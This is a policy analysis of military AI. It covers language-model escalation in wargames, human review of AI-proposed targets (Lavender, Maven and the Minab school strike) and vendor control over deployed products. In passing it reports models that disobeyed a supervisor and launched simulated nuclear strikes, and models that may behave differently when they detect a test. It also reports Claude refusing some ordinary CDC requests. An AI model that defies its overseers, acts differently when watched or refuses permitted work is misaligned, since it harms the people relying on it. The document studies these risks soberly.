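A model's aggression is hard to judge without a human comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis to three OpenAI models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. An American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team set rules for firing and for using a new AI weapon. In the second, after the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew, the team had to respond to Beijing.

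The models and the experts behaved broadly alike. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the experts and GPT-3.5 on 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were no closer to the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets.

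Expert teams that de-escalated in the first move had a 65 per cent chance of acting aggressively in the second. The chance was 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o, although the margins of error overlap.

Each model had to simulate a whole team of advisers, and did so badly. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the instructions told them to debate. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. A leader who asks one model to play a hawk, a dove and a sceptic may therefore get the same opinion from all three.

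Lamparth and colleagues also compared games with and without the president's three priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the priorities. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives, but a commander who had just asked for restraint would not expect that result.

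### From a game to a real command

Simulations don't support the broad claim that AI systems disregard the nuclear taboo. Payne's three models used nuclear weapons freely under rules that rewarded escalation, but all eight of Jensen's models almost always avoided recommending nuclear use. Some commentators still treat simulations as direct evidence about command. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026), for example, says that Payne's research "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo".

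The scenarios are artificial. When Jensen and colleagues added a "none of the above" option to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation. A fixed list of answers can therefore understate a model's tendency to bargain. But real planners also give leaders a short list of options, and reviewers could match most of the models' alternatives to an answer already on the list.

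A model may also behave differently if it detects that the crisis is a game. It might take more risks because nobody can die, or fewer because someone is checking. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that the crisis was a simulation, and the models still escalated. Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, which made no significant difference. Neither result is strong evidence about newer models, which may be better at detecting a test. A ministry could reduce the problem by running a model alongside its staff during real work, with its advice hidden from anyone making decisions.

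*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) provides the best evidence on how the wording of prompts affects escalation. They repeated the simulation by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

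The experiments show that escalation depends partly on how people set up the model, which weakens any claim that language models are aggressive by nature. But they covered only one model, with ten runs of each version, and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave way would have scored very well. And if fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, a careless or hawkish user may be able to raise it just as easily.

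Instructions may also fail to restrain a model. Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes (summarised in Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a model bought by a ministry today would behave. The methods are still useful, and the variation between models is a good reason to test each new version. In most of these simulations the model decided alone, whereas a leader can reject an adviser's output. The results therefore show what advice a leader might receive but do not predict what the leader would do.

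### What to measure before a model may advise

A defence ministry should test the complete system its staff will use, including the instructions, documents and software tools around the model. Jensen and colleagues warn that a configured system may behave differently from the model alone. The ministry should also set the pass marks before it sees the results. The limits below are starting points.

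| What to measure | How to test it | What should bar the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average aggression | Give the model and experienced officers the same crises, with and without a deadline | Advice clearly more forceful than the officers', in either condition |
| Rare extreme choices | Run at least 3,000 varied crises | Even one call for nuclear use, or for an attack on nuclear forces, that reviewers cannot justify from the briefing |
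| Consistency | Repeat each question 20 times, with new wording and a new order of options | Advice that switches between peaceful and violent action on more than 5 per cent of questions |
| Response to concessions | Use pairs of crises that differ only in whether the enemy pulls back | Equal or greater force after a verified concession in more than 10 per cent of pairs |
| Reporting uncertainty | Remove or falsify an important fact, and compare stated confidence with accuracy | Frequent failure to point out the problem, or "high confidence" in forecasts that are often wrong |

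The test for extreme choices needs many runs. If a model makes no extreme recommendation in ten independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 3,000 such runs, the upper limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. Even at that rate, a staff that asked 20 questions a day for a month would have a 45 per cent chance of receiving at least one extreme recommendation. The crises must also vary, since 3,000 runs of a Taiwan scenario are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a crisis over Kaliningrad.

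The consistency limit is strict. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, even the best model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 13 per cent of escalation questions. Officers disagree too, and the benchmark has no human answers, so a ministry should find out how often its own staff change their minds before it sets the limit. It could start with crises that people have already played in war games, such as the loss of a drone in Lin-Greenberg's.

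The ministry could use the scenario of the air base attacked by forty drones to test how a model responds to concessions. In one version, the enemy keeps launching drones after the raid. In the other, satellite pictures show its crews packing up, and its government offers talks. A sound model should recommend less force in the second version. The ministry should also include false offers, because an enemy could easily deceive a model that treated every concession as genuine.

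A model's statements of doubt are useful only if they affect its advice. In one of Payne's games, Claude's output included a warning that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but on the same turn Claude threatened the enemy's cities with nuclear weapons. Testers could give a model a recent picture of a playground and an old file that describes the same site as part of a military base, as the file on the school in Minab apparently did. The model should point out the discrepancy and stop recommending a strike until someone resolves it.

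A model that fails the test could still play the enemy in exercises or search for options the staff had missed. One that passes should advise only on the kinds of decision it was tested on, and should be retested after every update. None of the published results is strong enough to justify letting a model recommend nuclear use or an attack on nuclear forces, so human staff should prepare those options themselves.

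## Making human approval of targets more than a formality

A leader's power to reject a language model's advice, or an officer's power to refuse a target that software proposes, means little if that person has only a few seconds to decide, sees only what the software displays and expects trouble for saying no. They still have the authority to approve the strike and may be blamed if it goes wrong, but they have almost no influence on the outcome.

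### What real approval requires

Human approval is more than a formality if the reviewer could have found a good reason to refuse, and if refusing would have stopped the strike. The reviewer therefore needs enough time to examine the target and some information that does not come from the person or system that proposed it. The reviewer must also be able to interpret that information, which includes knowing where the software tends to fail. Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse without risking their career.

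Time is the easiest of these conditions to measure, but it is not enough. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had mislocated it. Reviewers had days to check the target, but their databases still showed the embassy at its former address. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. Crowds then attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and China suspended military contacts with the United States. No AI was involved. The review failed because the reviewers lacked independent information and the one person with doubts had no power to stop the attack.

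### How people respond to a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

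People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after its advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent among people with a middling background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course could make a reviewer more likely to accept bad advice from AI than no course would.

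Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, because the advice was often correct. Participants also got only about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to listen to anyone who sounded confident. The evidence about real AI experts is thin, since only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were already better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77 per cent in practice against 52 per cent.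 But a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. They estimated that a cadet had an 8 per cent chance of following wrong advice and a civilian 18 per cent.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging because it suggests reviewers can use information about a system's reliability. But West Point's training may not have caused the difference, since the academy selects its students and the civilians took part three years earlier.

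Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure may be too high, because the count may include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The 516 trials counted for the cadets are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). People do sometimes reject good advice from a machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they disregarded correct altitude data, but this experiment is weak evidence of how often that happens.

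Both experiments probably understate the danger in a real headquarters. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiments also did not test what people miss when a system gives no warning. Serving officers may be more tired than cadets and under pressure from a commander who wants the list finished. Kahn and colleagues call for tests on mid-career officers and sergeants.

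They cite an older finding, from a review of earlier research, that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. A better system may therefore produce fewer errors but leave reviewers more likely to miss each one that remains.

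### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries about six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on non-lethal tasks to lethal force with no human control. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular in every country.

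People who thought AI was beneficial in general were the most supportive of its military use. Support was also higher among people with hawkish views on foreign policy and, surprisingly, among those who saw greater risks in AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some in this last group may think their country needs the technology because it is dangerous.

The survey gives governments a democratic reason to keep people in control of lethal force, but it cannot show whether a particular arrangement keeps them in control. Someone who accepts an AI weapon "with human approval" probably imagines a person thinking about the target, and might answer differently after learning that the person had 15 seconds. The survey took place in January 2026, a month before the war with Iran, so it does not measure how Minab changed opinion.

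### The testimony about Lavender

The best-known claim that approval had become a formality concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to be militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that a sample check had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described approving dozens of targets a day and spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

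The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds probably incorrect and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence its commanders accepted.

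The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The officers were anonymous, and nobody has published records of how long the reviews took. But the military's denial describes what analysts were supposed to do, which may differ from what they did on a busy night.

If the testimony is accurate, a shortage of time doesn't fully explain the short reviews. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so an officer with no other duties could have spent much longer on each one. The larger problem would have been the low standard of review. Checking that the target was a man could not reveal that he merely shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. With an error rate of 10 per cent, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly, so a careful reviewer should have refused about one name in ten.

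### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The American campaign against Iran used an AI-assisted process for far more targets. A *Washington Post* report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the American total at 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, or about 460 a day. Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Five people familiar with the operations told the *Post* that both militaries were using Maven.

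Maven's main attraction is that it saves staff and time. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, a unit of 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the more than 2,000 who staffed the main American cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the eliminated work was probably routine, but each person who handled a file in 2003 had a chance to notice something wrong with it.

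No public evidence shows that Maven has attacked anything by itself. The Pentagon's official position is that a human is always in the loop, but that leaves out how long each person had to decide, what information they saw and how often they refused to approve a target.

### What investigators have established about Minab

American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. Estimates of the number killed range from at least 157, according to the monitoring group Airwars (2026), to the 182 reported by Iranian state media. Most were children. Within two weeks, a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible and blamed a "targeting error", according to Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*. Airwars notes that by June the United States had still not officially admitted harming civilians there and had said only that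 the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

The error behind the Minab school strike began in a database long before the war. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the inquiry. Years before the strike, satellite images had shown walls between the school and the base, separate entrances and a playground. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody updated the main database used for targeting. This is more troubling than the earlier account, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed the change, because the correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

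Three sources told CNN that the targeting software also displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports more of Bloomberg's findings. Working from the outdated record, Maven recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the war, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to cuts in their team.

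On this evidence, AI passed on a human error and may have made it harder to catch. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the attack, and nothing published suggests an image-recognition model mistook the school for a base. The sources also do not establish that whoever approved this target was among those who trusted Maven too much. A planner using the same record and paper maps could have chosen the same building, much as the CIA chose the wrong one in Belgrade. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person could have made that decision without checking the target carefully.

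The full findings were still unpublished on 23 October. They had reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and an official explained the delay by citing failures that went back years and involved several layers. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

Others have already judged the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission described the school as "clearly identifiable". If so, a minute spent checking a recent image might have saved it.

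### Calculating the time for each target

A simple formula gives the average time available for review:

**seconds per target = reviewers × seconds on duty ÷ targets**

Neither the American nor the Israeli military is known to have published how many people reviewed targets, so the staffing figures below are invented.

| Situation | Reviewers | Time on duty | Targets | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
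| Air base under attack | 1 | 10 minutes | 40 | 15 seconds |
| Ordinary day in the Iran war | 1 | 12 hours | 400 | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| Ordinary day in the Iran war | 10 | 8 hours | 400 | 12 minutes |
| First day of the Iran war | 10 | 8 hours | 1,000 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |

If two people have to check every target separately, each has half as much time per target. The formula also assumes that targets arrive evenly and reviewers never rest. If 100 of the day's 400 targets arrive in one hour, ten reviewers have six minutes for each instead of twelve.

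The formula can also make a review look more rushed than it was, because planners choose many fixed targets before a war. Ten reviewers who spent 30 days on the first day's 1,000 targets would have nearly two and a half hours for each. The school building had stood in the same place for years, so planners could have checked it early. Unless they compiled the list in a great hurry, its inclusion suggests that they had time to check and did not use it well.

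The operator at the air base would have 15 seconds for each of the 40 drones only if work started the moment the radar detected them and nobody needed time to pass on a report or fire. The commander's two minutes allow three seconds for each drone. The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, and many could not do the task reliably even when practicing without a time limit.

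Forty separate approvals would therefore add little here. A single decision about the whole group is less of a formality, because the commander has time to check for friendly drones and can still say no.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

A refusal rate near zero is the most obvious warning sign that approval has become a formality. Suppose reviewers refuse 2 of every 1,000 proposed targets, and a later audit finds that 20 of the 1,000 were wrong. Even if both refusals were correct, the reviewers caught only 10 per cent of the errors.

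A low rate can also mean that earlier checks removed most of the bad proposals. Other signs have innocent explanations too, so a commander should investigate before drawing conclusions.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers refuse almost nothing | Earlier staff had already removed the errors | Re-examine a random sample of approved targets |
| Every approval takes the same few seconds | Reviewers had studied the files beforehand | Look at when they opened the files |
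| Reviews get shorter as the list grows | The extra targets were simpler | Compare similar targets on quiet and busy days |
| Reviewers dismiss most warnings | Most of the warnings are false | Count how many dismissed warnings were right |
| Superiors overturn most refusals | The reviewers are inexperienced | Ask an outside expert to judge the same cases |

Most of these checks need a record of what each reviewer saw and how long they spent on it. The target records in the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would cover the system's data and reasoning, and adding the reviewer's actions would be sensible.

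### Restoring the reviewer's judgment

Careful review would require few extra staff compared with the number AI saves. Giving each of 1,000 targets ten minutes takes about 167 hours. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, finishing in one day requires 28 people, or 56 if two people check every target. Those 56 reviewers would be less than 3 per cent of the staff saved when 20 people with Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000. It would be harder to find reviewers who can read satellite images and know the country.

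When a force lacks such people, it should approve fewer targets. Commanders have a serious objection when targets move or are about to attack, because a missile launcher left alone for a day may fire on a city. But that is a poor reason to hurry a strike on a building that will still be there next week.

Reviewers can also spend more time on the riskier targets. If 40 of 400 targets are close to schools, embassies or nuclear forces, giving those an hour each and the rest five minutes takes 70 hours, compared with about 67 hours for giving every target ten minutes. The five-minute check must still include a recent image, because a school that the database lists as a base would be put in the five-minute group.

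A second source should be compulsory for any fixed target, and its errors should be independent of the first's. If one record in 200 were badly out of date, a list of 5,500 targets would include about 27 wrong sites. If new images exposed nine out of ten of them, about three would remain, whereas a second report copied from the database would expose none. The real error rates are unknown, but the benefit of an independent check is large under almost any assumption.

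The warnings ignored before the Minab strike suggest that advice to check again is too weak. For fixed targets, the software should block approval until someone has examined a recent image and recorded what it shows. A senior officer could override the block in an emergency, but would have to sign for it. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures since the strike and begun using AI more widely to verify intelligence. Software that compares new images with old records could examine far more sites than people can, but it would help much less if staff could click past its warnings as they did in February.

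The most direct way to test whether reviewers are paying attention is to seed the daily target list with false cases, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks or a base with a new playground. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, using software that projects images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a targeting staff seeded 1 per cent of a list of 400 targets a day, reviewers would see 120 false cases in a month. If they caught every one, the true miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be below 2.5 per cent. Seeding would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking when the software is nearly always right. The danger is that someone could attack a seeded target, so the system must remove each one as soon as the reviewer answers and make it impossible to send its coordinates to a weapon.

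Staff could also show reviewers the image first and ask what it depicts before revealing the proposed label, as the experiments did with the aircraft. A reviewer asked "What is this building?" seems more likely to notice a playground than one asked to confirm a naval base. Having the software explain its label is a less reliable remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations could increase misplaced trust, and that designs that made people verify the output themselves worked best.

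None of this helps a reviewer who is afraid to refuse. Pete Hegseth's memo on counter-drone equipment, which requires written reasons for refusals but not for approvals, is a bad model for targeting. Approving a target and refusing one should require the same short explanation. A refusal should also stand until a more senior officer overrules it in writing, so that a doubt like the one about the Belgrade embassy cannot be dropped after a telephone call.

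The commander who sets the number of targets and reviewers largely determines how carefully reviewers can examine each target. That commander should have to sign for the minimum review time and share responsibility for errors that a longer review would have caught. Ten reviewers working six hours a day, with a minimum of ten minutes per target, can review at most 360 targets a day. If the war plan calls for 400, the commander can add two reviewers or leave 40 targets until the next day.

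## Settling what a vendor may refuse, restrict or switch off

A commander who adds reviewers or postpones 40 targets until the next day still depends on companies. One may supply the software that proposes the targets, and another may run the satellite link that carries the order to attack. If a company can stop an operation, it has some of the control that governments have tried to keep for leaders and commanders, whether or not anyone recognises its right to use it.

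### Four powers a vendor may have

A vendor can decline to sell its product, restrict its use by contract, change how it behaves, or disable it during an operation. These actions affect a war in very different ways, though politicians and executives often call all of them a "veto".

| Power | When it takes effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to sell | Before a contract starts or when it ends | Google let its Project Maven contract lapse in 2019 |
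| Restricting use by contract | Whenever the customer obeys the contract | Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare |
| Changing how the product behaves | When the customer installs a new version, or at once if the vendor runs the system | SpaceX limited the use of Starlink to control drones in 2023 |
| Disabling it during operations | At once | SpaceX reportedly cut Starlink coverage near Kherson in 2022 |

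A vendor can limit what a force plans by refusing to sell or by restricting use in a contract. Neither stops an attack that has begun, because the force already has the product and can break the contract if it accepts the legal risk. The vendor can directly affect an operation under way by changing or disabling the product, but only if it can still reach it. A satellite company can cut off a user in seconds because it runs its own network, while a company that hands over a copy of a language model to run on someone else's computers may have no way to reach it.

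A vendor's refusal to sell may change little, as Google's withdrawal from Maven shows. Thousands of employees protested against the project in 2018, and Google announced it would not renew the contract. Other companies took over the work, and Maven kept growing. Google kept its own staff out of the project for a time, but in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

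Vendors can also disable a product to enforce a contract. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. Microsoft could enforce the restriction because it ran the servers, but this did not end the surveillance.

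### What nuclear contractors could refuse

Private companies built much of the American nuclear arsenal, but none could stop its use. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford during the Second World War for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It did not want to stay in the weapons business and left in 1946, when General Electric took over. From 1949 until 1993, a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia, whose engineers developed the coded locks on nuclear weapons. AT&T then chose not to renew the contract, and Martin Marietta replaced it.

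These companies could decline the work, and their engineers strongly influenced how safe the weapons were. But the government owned the plants, the nuclear material and the finished bombs. A contractor could not forbid the use of the bombs against a particular country, and had no means to disable one after delivery. When a contractor left, the buildings and most of the staff stayed.

AI companies own their models, sell mostly to civilians and replace each version within months. A government that loses an AI supplier cannot simply put another company in charge of the same model, the way the US government did with the nuclear facilities at Hanford and Sandia. The nuclear arrangement is still a useful precedent for what happens after delivery, because a company could leave the business but could not interfere with weapons already in service.

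### Starlink off Crimea, near Kherson and on the Russian side

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, since 2022. Accounts of the war often merge two episodes from September 2022, one off Crimea and one near Kherson.

Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, with explosive sea drones that used Starlink. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson later corrected this, saying coverage was already off and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". He also said that American sanctions stopped SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order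 from President Joe Biden to provide it.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had cut off a service Ukrainian troops were already using. According to the report, he told a senior engineer in 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included Kherson, where Ukraine was pushing back Russian forces, and at least 100 terminals lost service. Ukrainian sources in the report said that drones lost contact, artillery units struggled to aim and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. Ukraine retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November 2022, so any cut delayed the advance but did not stop it.

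By early 2026 Russian forces were also using Starlink terminals obtained through intermediaries, and had mounted some on attack drones. Ukraine's defence ministry asked SpaceX for help, and in February the company began blocking terminals in the country that Ukraine had not approved. Many Russian units lost their connections. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Ukrainian counterattacks that month probably took advantage of the disruption.

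| Episode | Who decided | By what right | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, September 2022 | Musk, after a Ukrainian request | A supplier's right not to extend its service, and possibly American sanctions | The sea drones could not complete their attack |
| Kherson, September 2022, as Reuters reported it | Musk | Ownership of the network; no known agreement with Ukraine allowed it | Ukrainian troops lost communications during an advance |
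| Approved list, February 2026 | Ukraine chose the terminals and SpaceX enforced the list | A government's right to license communications on its own territory | Russian units lost communications |

SpaceX used much the same technical ability near Kherson as it did against Russian units in 2026, but in 2026 the government responsible for defending the territory chose who would lose service. Near Kherson, if Reuters is right, a businessman overrode that government during a battle. The Crimea refusal falls between these two cases because Ukraine lost no service it already had but could not use that route to attack the fleet.

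Musk had some reason to fear escalation. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that American intelligence that autumn put the chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon at 50 per cent. But on 29 October Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones, and Russia responded by suspending its part in a grain-export agreement for a few days. This one outcome does not prove that the earlier raid would have been safe, but it suggests that Musk, who lacked a government's access to intelligence and diplomacy, overestimated the danger.

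In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. *The New York Times* reported that the contract let the Pentagon decide where some of the terminals would work. Control by contract is better than relying on an owner's goodwill, but it does not protect against breakdowns. In July 2025 a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front.

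### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over contract terms, but the Pentagon soon described the problem as a risk that the company might switch off its model during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

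The Pentagon accepted both restrictions at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

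Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei also argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the military needed a product the first treated as too dangerous to use.

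Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

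The United States attacked Iran on 28 February, a day after Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly called Claude's maker a security risk. American forces were running Claude within Maven during that campaign.

Michael gave two reasons to fear interference in operations. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses media reports in the court record to identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company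 had done to stop it.

The telephone call would be a serious problem if Anthropic proposed it as Michael described. The air-base commander could spend the whole two-minute decision window waiting for an executive to answer. Negotiating an exception during an attack would also give the company a real share in the decision. A fixed prohibition gives the company a much smaller share, because planners know about it beforehand and can choose another tool.

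### Why two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that a judge in San Francisco had suspended one of them on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other. It weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of vital technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision as well, Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

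Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A deployed model stays the same until the customer replaces it, and Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copies on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new version themselves before it went into use.

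The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment, and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue also requires a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy from whichever AI company it liked, but not that it could impose a penalty this broad for a disagreement.

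The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Good intentions made no difference under the majority's definitions of these words. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, "manipulate" meant to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" meant to decline to allow it.

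Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, warned that heavily restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic answered that it had no remote switch. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber". The judges also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

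Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She thought Congress had aimed it at people who sabotage products by deception.

The majority was right that a vendor can influence future operations through training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, although nobody had switched anything off. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model that refused requests in the same way during an air raid could do real harm.

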